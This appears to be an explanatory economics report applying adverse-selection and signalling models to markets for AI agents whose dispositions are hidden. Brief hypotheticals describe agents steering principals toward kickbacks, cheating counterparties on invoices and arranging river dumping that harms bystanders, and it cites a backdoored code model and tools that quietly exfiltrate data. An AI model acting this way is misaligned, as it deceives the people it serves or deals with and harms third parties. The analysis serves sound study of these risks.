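# Adverse selection in markets for AI agents whose dispositions cannot be observed

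## Akerlof's used cars and the conditions for a market to unravel

An AI agent is a software system that takes a general instruction from a person or firm, then plans and acts on its own, which can include buying, selling and bargaining. The people and firms it trades with usually cannot see whether it tends to cooperate with them or exploit them. Does this drive cooperative agents out of the market, as buyers' ignorance about quality can do to good used cars?

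The used-car example comes from the economics of asymmetric information, which studies trades in which one side knows something that matters to the other. Economists call a participant's hidden characteristic its type. Adverse selection occurs when, because types are hidden, the worse ones are over-represented among those who trade. Life insurers were discussing the problem in the 1860s, since the people keenest to buy cover tend to be those who expect to need it. In 1970 the American economist George Akerlof gave it a general form in a short paper about used cars. The *Journal of Political Economy* had rejected the paper, and its reviewers objected that if the argument were right, nobody could trade anything. The objection is partly fair, since most goods do trade, so it matters which features of Akerlof's example cause the market to collapse.

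### A market in which nothing sells

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"* (American slang for bad cars), started from the fact that owners learn over time how good their cars are, while buyers cannot tell good used cars from bad ones. In his numerical example, quality, q, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at q and a buyer values it at 1.5q, so if everyone could see quality and buyers had enough money, every car would be sold.

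Now suppose that only the owners can see quality. Good and bad cars must then sell at a single price, p, and an owner will sell only if the car is worth no more than p to keep. For any price up to 2, the quality of the cars on offer therefore runs evenly from 0 to p, with an average of p/2. A car of average quality is worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, to a buyer, which is less than the price. Above 2, all the owners will sell, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. Buyers would pay more than the average car is worth to them at any price, so no cars sell.

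Suppose buyers begin by assuming that every car is for sale. Average quality would be 1, so they offer 1.50. At that price, the owners of the best quarter of the cars, those with quality above 1.50, keep them. The average quality of the remaining cars is 0.75, so buyers cut their offer to 1.125, and the owners of cars between 1.125 and 1.50 withdraw. The next offers are about 0.84 and 0.63, and the price keeps falling by a quarter each round toward zero. Unraveling is this step-by-step withdrawal of the better types as the average falls.

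Akerlof also calculated the loss from the collapse. The average car has quality 1 and would be worth half a unit more to a buyer than to its owner, so a market of N cars loses N/2 in potential gains from trade. He concluded that dishonesty in business does harm by driving away honest trade as well as by taking money from cheated customers. In his example nobody buys, so no customer is cheated and the whole loss comes from sales that never take place.

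The market collapses because owners know more about their cars than buyers do. Akerlof noted that trade recovers if owners and buyers hold the same estimates of each car's quality, even if those estimates are rough. If both knew only that the average car has quality 1, an owner would value a car at 1 and a buyer would value it at 1.5, so any price in between would suit them both. They would misjudge particular cars, but owners of good cars would have no reason to withhold them from sale. This matters for AI agents because their makers may know little more about them than their buyers do.

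### When trade survives

Small changes to the example bring trade back. If quality runs evenly from 1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 2, and the valuations stay the same, every owner will sell at a price of 2. Average quality is then 1.5 and the average car is worth 2.25 to a buyer, so the whole market trades, even though the gain from each sale is still half the owner's valuation. The original market failed because some cars were nearly worthless, and a rule that kept those cars off the market would have restored trade. Larger gains from trade would also restore it with the full range of quality, but buyers would have to value a car at at least twice what its owner does.

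*Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to the Nobel prize that Akerlof shared with Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz, gives the general condition for good cars to leave the market, which is that their owners value them at more than buyers would pay for an average car. Suppose a lemon is worth $1,000 to its owner and $1,500 to a buyer, and a sound car is worth $2,000 to its owner and $3,000 to a buyer. If a third of the cars are lemons, the average car is worth $2,500 to buyers. That is more than the $2,000 at which owners of sound cars will sell, so every car trades. Owners of sound cars still get $500 less than an informed buyer would pay, and owners of lemons get $1,000 more. If three quarters are lemons, the average falls to $1,875, so owners of sound cars leave. Only lemons then trade, and buyers know that they are lemons.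 With these numbers, sound cars leave the market once lemons make up more than two thirds of the total.

A market with hidden types may trade in full, shrink to its worst part or vanish. *Adverse Selection in the Wholesale Used Car Market* (Genesove, 1993) lists four conditions necessary for it to shrink or vanish. One side must know the quality better than the other, and both sides must care about it. The better-informed side must not set the price, because a high asking price might reveal the quality. Warranties and reputations must leave some doubt. Akerlof's arithmetic also depends on some other features, which are easy to miss because used cars naturally have them.

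One condition is that the better types lose more by trading at the average price. The owner of a sound car has a better outside option, meaning what a participant gets by staying out of the market, because a sound car is worth more to keep. If it were worth no more to its owner than a lemon, the owners of both would sell at the same prices and the average price would never fall. Owners must also be free to keep their cars when the price is too low. Someone who is emigrating next week sells a good car as readily as a bad one, so a market full of such sellers would not unravel.

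For a market to unravel, the buyers who decide what to pay must also be affected by quality. Genesove illustrates this with an extreme case about dealers who buy cars from one another. If their retail customers could not recognise quality at all, a dealer would get the same money for a good car as for a bad one, so dealers would bid the same for every car, however much the eventual drivers suffered. In practice some customers spot faults on the lot, and a third of dealers' sales came with a warranty, so dealers do care about quality, but only to the extent that customers can notice faults or make the dealer pay for them.

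### What happened in real used-vehicle markets

*The Market for Used Cars* (Emons and Sheldon, 2002) summarises early tests that Eric Bond ran on pickup trucks in 1982 and 1984. Bond compared the maintenance of trucks their owners had bought new with that of trucks bought used. After allowing for age and mileage, he found no difference among trucks less than ten years old, and so no evidence that the used ones had worse hidden quality. Among older trucks, those that had recently changed hands needed more repairs.

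Genesove tested for adverse selection where one would expect to find it, at a wholesale auction where dealers sell cars to other dealers. Each car spent about a minute and a half at the auction block, and bidders could look at the running engine and sit inside but could not test the brakes. He compared two kinds of seller. In his survey, new-car dealers, who also sell used cars, sent about 55% of their trade-ins from model year 1984 to wholesale, while dealers who sold only used cars sent about 28%. A dealer who sells most of its trade-ins at wholesale must be selling good ones along with the bad, whereas a dealer who keeps most of them is probably getting rid of the worst. If bidders understood this, they should have paid more for cars from the new-car dealers.

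Genesove found a premium of 17%, or about $400, on 1984 cars. He had expected one on 1985 cars too, but found none that he could distinguish from zero. A joint test gave a p-value of 0.11, which means that a pattern at least this strong would turn up about one time in nine if there were no adverse selection. He called his evidence weak. The auctions were flourishing, with some 300 of them in the United States and Canada selling about 5 million vehicles in 1987. Genesove's explanation is that dealers have a reason to sell that is unrelated to a car's faults. The cars they take in trade do not match the cars their own customers want, so they have to swap stock, and good cars come to auction along with the rest.

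Emons and Sheldon used inspection records from the Swiss canton of Basle-City for cars of model year 1985. Of the cars that private owners were selling, 53% had no defect, against 75% of cars that came in for a routine check and 83% of cars that dealers were selling. After they allowed for mileage and other differences, a privately sold car was 27% more likely than a randomly chosen one to have a defect, and a dealer's car was 10% less likely. The private figure comes from only 165 cars. Emons and Sheldon also warn that a worse pool is weak evidence of adverse selection by itself, since buyers may knowingly accept a poor car for a low price. They therefore looked at resale and found that buyers were most likely to resell a car early in their ownership, which fits people who discover faults after the purchase and pass the car on. They concluded that the lemons problem exists but is not widespread.

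The newest field evidence comes from Blundell, Gu and colleagues (2026), who in *Durables and lemons* used Danish registers that link every car to its owner's income and wealth from 1992 to 2009. They estimate that an owner who sells after one year loses 12% of the original price because buyers cannot tell good cars from bad, on top of 19% for ordinary depreciation. The 12% penalty halves in the second year, and *Can You Sell a Good Used Car?* (2026), their short account of the study, puts it near zero after eight or nine years. The registers do not record car quality, so the estimate comes from a model fitted to how long people keep their cars, and is only as reliable as that model. The penalty makes people keep their cars longer, but the market survives because some households lose income and have to sell their cars, good or bad, and others accept the loss to have a new car. The penalty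 shrinks when incomes become less certain, because more good cars come up for sale.

Hendel and Lizzeri (1999), in *Adverse Selection in Durable Goods Markets*, added a market for new cars to Akerlof's set-up and found that the used market in their model never shuts down, even when sellers know far more than buyers.

All these studies are limited because researchers can collect prices and repair records only from a market that exists. Akerlof's own example of a market that had nearly disappeared was private medical insurance for Americans over 65. In a 1956 survey, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31% of people over 65. He thought higher premiums would attract only the sick, so no premium would cover the claims. But most medical insurance came through employers, and most people over 65 had stopped working, which could also explain the drop. The used-vehicle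 evidence is firmer, and it supports the conclusion that hidden quality lowers prices and slows trade but rarely closes a market in which people have other reasons to sell.

### Signals, menus, guarantees and reputations

Traders also act against the problem themselves. In signalling, which Spence analysed, the informed side does something that takes effort, but less effort for better types, as when able workers acquire education that would take less able ones more effort than the higher wage is worth. In screening, which Michael Rothschild and Stiglitz analysed, the uninformed side offers a choice of contracts and lets people sort themselves, as when an insurer sells full cover at a high premium and partial cover at a low one, and the high-risk customers choose full cover. A guarantee moves the risk of a bad car from the buyer to the seller. When a seller has a reputation or brand name,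 buyers can punish poor quality by not buying from that seller again.

When such devices work, the result is a separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which different types act differently and so can be told apart. In a pooling equilibrium, all types act the same way, so nobody can distinguish them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences stresses that signalling fails unless its cost differs enough between types. This is a problem for software, because an agent set up to exploit people can produce courteous and reassuring messages as easily as an honest one.

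The opposite of unraveling can also happen. If the owner of a good car can prove its quality, the owner does so. Buyers then mark down every car that comes without proof, so the owners of the next-best cars have to prove theirs, until all but the worst type have revealed themselves. An economics lecturer at MIT describes this full-disclosure result and Akerlof's as rough inverses. Which of the two applies to AI agents depends on whether anyone can verify an agent's dispositions, which audits try to do.

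### From cars to AI agents

A factory that needs its waste removed might license an AI agent from a software company and have it negotiate with waste hauliers. The factory is the principal, the party that buys, instructs or deploys the agent and receives the agent's gains. The agent is a delegate, as a human purchasing manager would be. The hauliers are counterparties, who deal with the delegate and can in principle refuse. People who live along the nearby river are bystanders. The deal may affect them, but they are not party to it and cannot refuse it.

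The example contains two markets. In the first, the factory acquires an agent from the software company, which knows more about the agent than the factory does, as the used-car owner knew more about the car than the buyer. In the second, the agent deals with hauliers, and the factory is the better-informed side. A bad disposition, meaning a stable tendency to exploit others, affects the two markets differently depending on who suffers from it.

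Suppose first that the agent steers the factory towards hauliers who pay a commission to the software company. This is close to Akerlof's case, because the harm falls on the factory, which also judged what the agent was worth. A factory that suspects such steering will pay less for every agent on sale, and a company that has spent money on making a loyal one may not recover it.

Now suppose the agent promises hauliers prompt payment and then disputes every invoice. This harms the hauliers and benefits the factory, so the factory has no reason to pay less for such an agent and may well pay more. Any discount has to come from the hauliers. If they cannot tell which agents will pay, they will add a surcharge for everyone, ask for the money in advance or refuse to deal with agents at all, and a factory with a fair-dealing agent will suffer along with the others. Whether that factory then withdraws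 depends on its outside option. A sound car is worth more than a lemon to an owner who keeps it, but it is far from clear that a fair-dealing agent is worth more than a dishonest one when neither is making deals. The economist Robert Frank modelled much the same situation, with honest and dishonest partners who look alike.

Finally, the agent and a haulier may agree on a very cheap contract under which the waste goes into the river. Both firms gain, so neither has any reason to value the agent less for arranging it. The residents aren't party to the contract, so they can't refuse it or offer a lower price. Akerlof's mechanism starts with buyers who pay less because they fear a loss, but here the people who stand to lose aren't buyers. Such a market could stay active for years without its prices reflecting the harm to bystanders.

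These cases also show why disposition must be distinguished from capability, which is how well an agent can do what it sets out to do. Every buyer wants more capability, just as every buyer wants a better car, and a factory will notice fairly soon if its agent cannot read a contract. Buyers may disagree about disposition, since the factory may like the tendency that hauliers fear. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey of open questions for economists, describes a market in which the value of an agent depends on which agents other people have bought. One kind may do well because it can exploit another. Capability makes the problem worse, because a skilled agent that means to cheat does more damage than a clumsy one.

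Markets for agents also differ from the used-car market in that the principal often knows the type and sometimes sets it, whereas car owners don't choose whether the car they already own is a lemon. A firm that deploys an agent can write the agent's standing instructions, which Hadfield and Koh note are generally hidden, or train the model further on the firm's own data. They also describe a game in which people first choose their agents' preferences and then let the agents bargain, and they raise the possibility of a race to the bottom that destroys the gains from trade. Economists would usually call this kind of hidden choice moral hazard, the problem of unobservable actions, and keep adverse selection for types that are already fixed. But Akerlof described the same incentive on his first page. When buyers judge by the average, the returns to good quality go mostly to the whole group of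 sellers, so each seller has a reason to supply something worse. Cooperative agents could thus become scarce because principals switch to the other kind, even if nobody withdraws an agent from the market.

However, it is uncertain how much control principals have over what they get. Hadfield and Koh stress that even developers cannot be sure what a trained model is pursuing, and they cite work questioning whether current language models have stable preferences at all. If neither the maker nor the buyer knows an agent's disposition, the market for acquiring agents resembles Akerlof's case of shared ignorance, in which trade continues at a price that reflects average quality. It becomes a lemons market when the maker withholds test results.

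They also cite a study in which researchers trained a language model to slip security flaws into the code that users asked for, and the model then suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin. If a habit of harming one group of people commonly spreads in this way, an agent that cheats counterparties will sometimes harm its principal too, which gives the principal its own reason to pay less for it. But that model was trained for an experiment, and the result doesn't show how often an agent built to drive hard bargains for its owner would harm the owner as well.

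## People buying AI systems whose quality they cannot see

An AI system that does its job badly is the closest AI parallel to a defective used car, because the defect harms the person who relies on it. Two experiments with money at stake have put people into markets for AI systems whose quality they cannot see. Other researchers have modelled online directories where AI agents look for other agents and tools to do work for them.

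### Choosing among good and bad systems

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, recruited 330 paid participants through the website Prolific. Each made 30 decisions, ten in each of three tasks: judging from a photograph whether a patch of skin showed signs of cancer, deciding whether to approve a loan, and telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. They could answer themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. A right answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten cents, and a wrong one earned nothing. After each decision, participants learned whether the answer was right. The program then replaced all ten systems with new ones, keeping the number of bad systems the same, so nobody could find a good system and stay with it.

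Each system had an accuracy score from testing and a rating for the quality of its training data, which determined whether that accuracy would carry over to new cases. Good systems scored about 90%, had good data and were right 90% of the time. Lemons all had poor data and were right only 15% of the time. Two thirds of the lemons could be identified by their test scores of about 65%, but the other third scored as high as the good systems. (In one passage Erlei and colleagues write that lemons are wrong 15% of the time, but the payoffs they used fit only lemons that are right 15% of the time.) Every task had two possible answers, so lemons did much worse than random guessing, and probably worse than most poor systems that people could actually buy.

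The experiment varied how many of the ten systems were lemons (three, six or nine) and what information participants saw. With no disclosure, participants saw only the systems' names. With partial disclosure they also saw accuracy scores, and with full disclosure they saw data quality too, which was enough to identify every good system. Erlei and colleagues tested no disclosure and partial disclosure with each number of lemons, using 50 participants per combination. They tested full disclosure only with nine lemons, using 30 participants.

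Participants who used a system gave up the chance to earn coins by deciding alone. Based on earlier studies, Erlei and colleagues assumed that people would get 55% of these decisions right, earning an average of 16.5 coins a round. A system picked at random would earn them an average of 20.25 coins if three of the ten are lemons, 13.5 if six are, and 6.75 if nine are. To earn the most, a participant should therefore delegate every decision when there are three lemons and none when there are six or nine.

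Accuracy scores change this advice in one case. People can skip the low scorers, and a system with a high score is then worth about 24 coins with three lemons, 19.5 with six and 10 with nine. Partial disclosure should therefore make the market with six lemons worth using. With nine, three of the four high scorers are lemons, and it still pays to decide alone. (Some entries in the study's own table of predictions differ from these values by up to 1.5 coins, but all of them point the same way.)

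Participants followed this advice only loosely. In the no-disclosure and partial-disclosure groups combined, they delegated 60% of decisions when there were three lemons, 48% when there were six and 33% when there were nine. Erlei and colleagues also asked them to guess how many of the ten systems were lemons. Their guesses were too high when there were three and too low when there were six or nine, and did not improve noticeably with experience.

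Partial disclosure had no detectable effect on how often people delegated, but it helped them choose better systems. Without it, they picked lemons about as often as chance would predict, whereas partial disclosure helped them avoid many of the low scorers and earn 36 more coins per ten-decision task when there were three lemons, and 24 more when there were six. Erlei and colleagues note that this was enough to offset a doubling of the number of lemons. With nine lemons, the gain was 8 coins, too small to distinguish from zero.

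With full disclosure, participants knew which system was right 90% of the time, yet they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. They earned 91 more coins per task than people with no information, but over the whole study they earned 147 coins, or nearly a fifth, less than if they had always delegated.

### Why disclosure helped less than theory predicts

In the experiment, accuracy scores changed which system people picked but not whether they used the market, although the theory predicts that information changes both. Erlei and colleagues tested whether the scores led people who performed worse than the available systems to delegate more, and people who performed better to delegate less. They did not find this pattern in any of the three tasks, so the share of participants who made the most profitable choice did not rise.

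The scores also became harder to use as lemons became more common. A participant who saw six low scores could work out that about nine systems were lemons and that most of the high scores were misleading, but this takes several steps of reasoning in every round. Erlei and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the most careful participants may have stopped delegating when there were nine lemons, which would leave less careful people making the choices.

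Neither explanation covers full disclosure, where the reasoning was trivial. There, Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control, and distrust that persists despite the evidence, none of which they measured. They also mention risk aversion, but participants' self-rated willingness to take risks did not predict how often they delegated. People who knew a task better delegated less. This could fit overconfidence, since participants described themselves as fairly unfamiliar with all three tasks.

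In economists' full-disclosure result, good sellers escape the average price by proving that they are good. This remedy for hidden quality assumes that buyers act on the proof, but here even a seller with perfect proof would have lost about four decisions in ten to people who preferred their own judgement.

### A weaker negotiator that its owners did not notice

Participants in that experiment at least learned after every round whether the system had been right. Negotiation gives much less feedback, because a seller who gets $38 for a broken bicycle does not see what a better negotiator would have got for it. *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran for 69 of its employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each employee about which belongings they wanted to sell and what they might buy, and Anthropic gave each person's agent $100 to spend.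 The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the company's workplace chat without consulting anyone.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, and nobody knew that the models differed. Employees exchanged goods based only on the results of one all-Opus run, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

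Agents running Opus, the stronger model, sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku agents did (p = 0.030) and bought it for $2.45 less (p = 0.015). Each gap was about a fifth of the $12 median price. The bicycle that Haiku sold for $38 went for $65 when Opus sold it to the same buyer. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Anthropic warns that the price estimates are based on completed sales and may overstate the advantage if Opus was also better at finding promising deals.

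Participants did not seem to notice. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Anthropic also asked the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other to rank their results. Seventeen ranked their Opus run higher and 11 their Haiku run, a split that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.345). With so few people, a mild preference for Opus could have gone undetected. But these participants could compare both sets of results, which an ordinary customer could not do.

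Akerlof's buyers lower their offers because they know that lemons exist, but people who don't suspect that some agents are weaker have no reason to offer less. The market then stays at full size, and people with weak agents keep losing money to the people they deal with. A company that pays to run a better model earns nothing extra, so it has a reason to switch to the cheaper one.

Anthropic's experiment could not show whether companies or customers would behave this way, since nobody paid for an agent or could turn one down. Real customers can usually see the name of the model they are buying, which should help. But *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a company selling access to a named model could run a smaller or compressed version without telling customers, so they have to take even the name on trust.

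### Directories that publish claims without evidence

The buyer may itself be an agent. Suppose a planning agent needs to review a contract, and it searches a directory and hires another agent that offers to summarise clauses about who compensates whom for losses. The hired agent runs on a cheap model that writes fluent legal prose but mixes up the parties. The summary looks fine, and the mistake goes into the final report. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, uses this example to argue that such directories have the structure of Akerlof's market.

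Two technical standards govern much of this traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets an AI system find and use outside tools. Programs called servers list the name, description and required input format of each tool. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents call on one another, and each agent lists its skills on an "agent card". Mittal points out that neither format has a field for how often a tool or agent gets the right answer, where it does worse, what evidence supports the claim, or when to recheck it. A reliable provider and an unreliable one can therefore publish identical entries. Errors also accumulate when agents pass work along a chain. If three agents are each right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 61% of the time.

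In Mittal's model, some providers are reliable and others are not, and callers give more work or higher fees to those they believe are reliable. Claims are free, so unreliable providers make the same claims as reliable ones. Callers therefore learn nothing from the claims and treat every provider as average, which is a pooling equilibrium. A provider that spends money on becoming reliable looks no different to callers, so no provider does.

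A test can break this pattern if it is harder for unreliable providers to pass. Let *g* be the gain from passing for reliable, and let *c* be the extra cost to an unreliable provider of keeping up the false claim, including any business it loses later. Honest advertising is stable when *c* > *g*. Suppose a reputation for reliability is worth $10 on a job. An unreliable provider does better to admit that it is unreliable if faking the reputation costs $12, but it will lie if faking costs $8. If reliable providers also pay to take the test, their cost must be at most *g*, and the total cost of faking must still exceed *g*.

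Reputation can supply part of *c*. Mittal estimates that a false claim loses a provider future business worth roughly δ*pg*/(1 − δ), where *p* is the chance that callers detect the falsehood in any period and δ is the weight the provider gives to next period's earnings relative to this period's. If δ is 0.9, this loss exceeds *g* when *p* is above one in nine. If δ is 0.5, it can't exceed *g* even if callers detect every falsehood. Reputation alone therefore won't restrain a provider that expects to start again under a new name. Mittal accepts that the problem may have no solution where identities are disposable or nobody can check the answers.

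The paper presents a model but no measurements of a live system. In its simulation, unreliable providers are right 55% of the time and reliable ones 92%. The simulated market collapses without tests and recovers once *c* exceeds *g*, but Mittal chose those numbers and says they are not evidence about real directories. Mittal also writes that the provider knows its true quality and the caller doesn't, which is in tension with the paper's statement that language models often make false claims because they misjudge themselves. A provider that sincerely overrates its agent is closer to Akerlof's case of shared ignorance, in which trade continues.

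Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared the descriptions of 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers with the code behind them. They asked a language model whether each description agreed with its code and, separately, whether the two conflicted, then used a further query to settle any disagreement between the answers. They found that 9.93% of the descriptions did not match the code. The most common fault was overclaiming, as when a tool offers to search local and cloud files but searches only local ones. Some mismatches may come from outdated documentation, so the figure is not a rate of deliberate lying. It also does not measure reliability, because a tool can do what its description says and do it badly.

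Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, tried to start 400 servers drawn at random from those in the official directory that can run on a user's own machine. Only 48.8% made a working connection, and 37.5% never started at all. Users discover these faults before relying on a server, so the faulty servers are not lemons in Akerlof's sense. Afsar found that 66.7% of the servers on a small, hand-picked list worked, so hand-picking can screen out many of these visible faults. The directory's own data could not have helped with this screening, because it consists of what publishers declare about themselves.

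### Whether good providers withdraw

Several of Akerlof's conditions clearly hold. Buyers often can't judge an AI system before they use it, they bear the consequences of its mistakes, and a provider usually knows more than they do. But buyers respond less predictably than in his model. The participants in Erlei and colleagues' experiment used the market too little when most systems were good and too much when most were lemons. If real customers did the same, good providers would lose sales in markets where most systems are good, and markets with mostly lemons would last longer than they should.

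The biggest difference from the used-car market is what a seller keeps by refusing to sell. An owner who refuses a low price for a sound car still has a sound car. A company that withholds a good agent saves the cost of running it, and perhaps frees some computing power for other work, but it keeps nothing that a sale would have taken away, because software can serve any number of customers. It will therefore stay in the market as long as the average price covers its running costs, even if it never recovers what it spent on development. In Mittal's version, reliable providers leave only when the average price is worth less to them than their alternative. Erlei and colleagues similarly assume, in passing, that good systems cost more to supply, so a falling price drives out their sellers first. Good AI models often do cost more to run, which makes withdrawal possible, but the larger danger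 is probably that nobody will pay to build the next good one.

Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning*, modelled a client hiring an agent without seeing its ability or effort. The client can tie payment only to the result, and both sides get zero if they make no contract, whatever the agent's ability. A better agent can expect to earn more than a worse one, so better agents would be the last to leave the market unless they also cost more to run. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless expect hidden ability to slow the adoption of new agents and lower what clients will pay for them, a milder outcome than market collapse. They do not test this prediction.

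*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulates a freelancing site where language-model agents bid for jobs. Each agent has a skill level that neither it nor the clients can see, and a public rating based on past results. In every round, an agent either bids for work or gives up that round's income to train. When clients could see only ratings and paid a flat fee, good work improved an agent's rating but earned it no extra money at the time. Tying pay to the quality of the result raised the average benefit to clients from 0.31 to 0.66 on the simulation's scale. Agents also trained more on average, but this effect varied with how the site calculated ratings. When the site published the previous round's winning prices, agents trained less because they undercut one another, and average winning bids late in the simulation were 61% of the client's budget instead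 of 71%.

These results fit the view that hidden quality causes harm through its effect on investment, but agents in the simulation could only bid or train, not leave the market. None of the other evidence shows providers leaving either. Erlei and colleagues fixed the sellers and the price, Anthropic assigned the agents, and Mittal derived the point at which good providers leave but did not observe any leaving. According to Afsar, the official MCP directory grew from 16,548 servers to 24,135 between 14 July and 22 August 2026, so providers are not leaving it in large numbers. This growth doesn't show whether the better servers are becoming scarcer.

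### Why ability is a poor guide to disposition

In most of these settings, poor ability eventually shows up in poor results, but a bad disposition may not. One fault in Shi and colleagues' classification is a tool that searches a user's files correctly while sending the search terms to an outside server. The user gets the right answer every time, so the kind of feedback Erlei and colleagues gave their participants would make the tool look excellent.

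The experiments also barely test disposition. Erlei and colleagues define their AI systems only by error rates, and in Chiu and colleagues' main simulations an agent's skill determines the quality of its work, so it can't choose to do a job badly. Anthropic's market came closer to testing disposition, since some employees told their agents to bargain hard and others asked them to be friendly. Hard bargaining had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale or on the price, once Anthropic controlled for the higher asking prices of the people who requested it. But those people were dealing with colleagues, and hard bargaining is not cheating. Researchers have studied deceptive AI sellers in other simulated markets.

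Mittal's condition also becomes much harder to meet. It depends on a test that costs the worse type more to pass. A test of ability meets that requirement, because an agent that can't read contracts will struggle with questions about them. But a waste-disposal agent that promises prompt payment and then disputes every invoice may read contracts perfectly. It passes such a test at the same cost as an honest agent, which makes that part of *c* zero. Only the business it loses after detection can then restrain it, and the hauliers who would detect the cheating did not buy the agent.

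## Frank's model of honest and dishonest partners who look alike

A haulier who cannot tell a fair-dealing purchasing agent from one that disputes every invoice has a problem that people had with one another long before software existed. Two people could gain by working together, but each could gain more by cheating the other. If dishonest people look like honest ones and earn more from each deal, it is puzzling that any honest people are left. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, asked whether a self-interested person would choose to have a conscience, and answered with a model in which people develop whatever tastes help them solve a certain kind of market failure. Frank (1988), in *Passions within Reason*, made the wider argument about human emotions.

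### Why a conscience can pay

In these market failures, people would gain if they could bind themselves now to do something they will not want to do later. Frank gives the example of Jones, who owns a $200 leather briefcase that Smith would like to steal. Going to court to get it back would cost Jones $300 in earnings. If Jones cares only about money, he will not go to court, and Smith, who knows this, can safely take the briefcase. If Smith knows that Jones has a temper and would go to court whatever it cost, he leaves the briefcase alone, and Jones keeps it without losing any earnings.

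Honesty can be an advantage in the same way. The economist Thomas Schelling described a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears the victim will go to the police. The victim gladly promises not to. Both know the victim will have no reason to keep the promise once free, so the kidnapper reluctantly decides to kill him. Frank argues that emotions such as guilt supply the missing guarantee. Others can believe the promises of a person who would feel terrible about breaking them, and will seek that person out for deals that depend on trust.

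Frank compares feelings such as guilt to a tax on certain kinds of behaviour, because guilt discourages cheating without ruling it out. He also asks readers to imagine losing an envelope with their name and $1,000 in it, and to think of someone outside the family who would return it even though nobody would ever know if they kept it. He expects that most people can name somebody, usually a close friend. But a friend who would return $1,000 without hesitation might keep $50,000, or might keep a stranger's envelope. Frank still thinks that some people are generally more honest than others, but a disposition in his sense varies with the stakes and the other person involved.

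Other economists had already noticed that an apparently irrational disposition could be profitable. Akerlof published a version of the idea in 1983. According to Frank, they had not asked how other people would find out that someone had such a disposition, which earns nothing if no one knows about it.

### Earnings when honesty is hidden, visible or costly to check

Accounts of the model usually give each partner 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, meaning that they cheat. If only one defects, the defector earns 6 and the other partner earns nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each partner earns 2 more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Cooperators always cooperate, defectors always defect, and *h* is the share of cooperators in the population.

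If nobody can tell the two types apart, people pair up at random. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability *h* and earns 4, and otherwise earns nothing, for an average of 4*h*. A defector earns 6 with probability *h* and 2 otherwise, for an average of 2 + 4*h*. Defectors therefore always earn 2 more on average. If the type that earns more becomes more common, perhaps because people imitate success, cooperators eventually disappear. Average earnings across the population are 2 + 2*h*, so they fall from 4 when everyone cooperates to 2 when nobody does. Even the defectors end up poorer than they would have been in an honest population, but nobody could gain at any point by becoming honest alone.

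In *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, a short teaching text, Frank imagines the opposite case, in which every defector is born with a letter D on the forehead. Cooperators then deal only with one another and earn 4, while defectors can deal only with other defectors and earn 2, so defectors die out. Since honest and dishonest people live side by side, he concludes that checking people's honesty must be possible but costly.

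Suppose a cooperator can pay 1 to learn with certainty whether a possible partner is honest. Cooperators who pay find one another and earn 3 after the cost. Those who don't check earn 4*h* on average, where *h* is the share of cooperators in the population, so checking is worthwhile only when *h* is below 0.75. Below that level, cooperators check and earn 3 while defectors, left to pair with one another, earn 2, so *h* rises. Above it, cooperators stop checking because most partners are honest. Defectors then earn 2 more than cooperators, and *h* falls. The population therefore hovers around three quarters cooperators and one quarter defectors.

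More generally, if checking costs *c*, the population settles where *h* = 1 − *c*/4. A cost of 0.4 gives 90% cooperators and a cost of 1.6 gives 60%, which fits Frank's conclusion that costlier detection means more defectors. If the cost is above 2, cooperators who check earn less than the 2 that defectors get from one another. Cooperators then do worse than defectors whether they check or not, and they die out. With these payoffs, a population will end up either at least half honest or entirely dishonest. The calculation assumes that cooperators can always find one another, however few of them there are.

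### When people can stay out of the market

In the hidden-type version, defectors replace cooperators until none remain. Nobody withdraws, because everyone has to deal with somebody, so the market does not yet unravel. It does once an outside option is added. The extension that follows uses Frank's payoffs but is not his.

Suppose anyone who stays out of the market earns 2.4, and *h* starts at 0.7. Cooperators earn 2.8 and defectors 4.8, so both types take part. Because defectors earn more, their share grows and *h* slowly falls. Once *h* drops below 0.6, cooperators earn less than 2.4 and leave. The defectors can then deal only with one another and earn 2, so they leave too. The market unravels in two stages, a slow change in who takes part and then a sudden exit. During the slow stage, everyone still earns more than they would outside, so a count of participants would give no warning.

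The market would also be hard to restart. If everyone came back at once and 60% of them were honest, cooperators would earn 2.4, the same as they do outside, while defectors would earn 4.4. Defectors therefore have much more reason to return, and cooperators who expect this will stay away. How far the market shrinks depends on the outside option. If staying out paid 1.5 instead of 2.4, cooperators would leave when *h* fell below 0.375, but defectors would stay and earn 2 from one another, much as sellers of lemons keep trading after sellers of sound cars have left.

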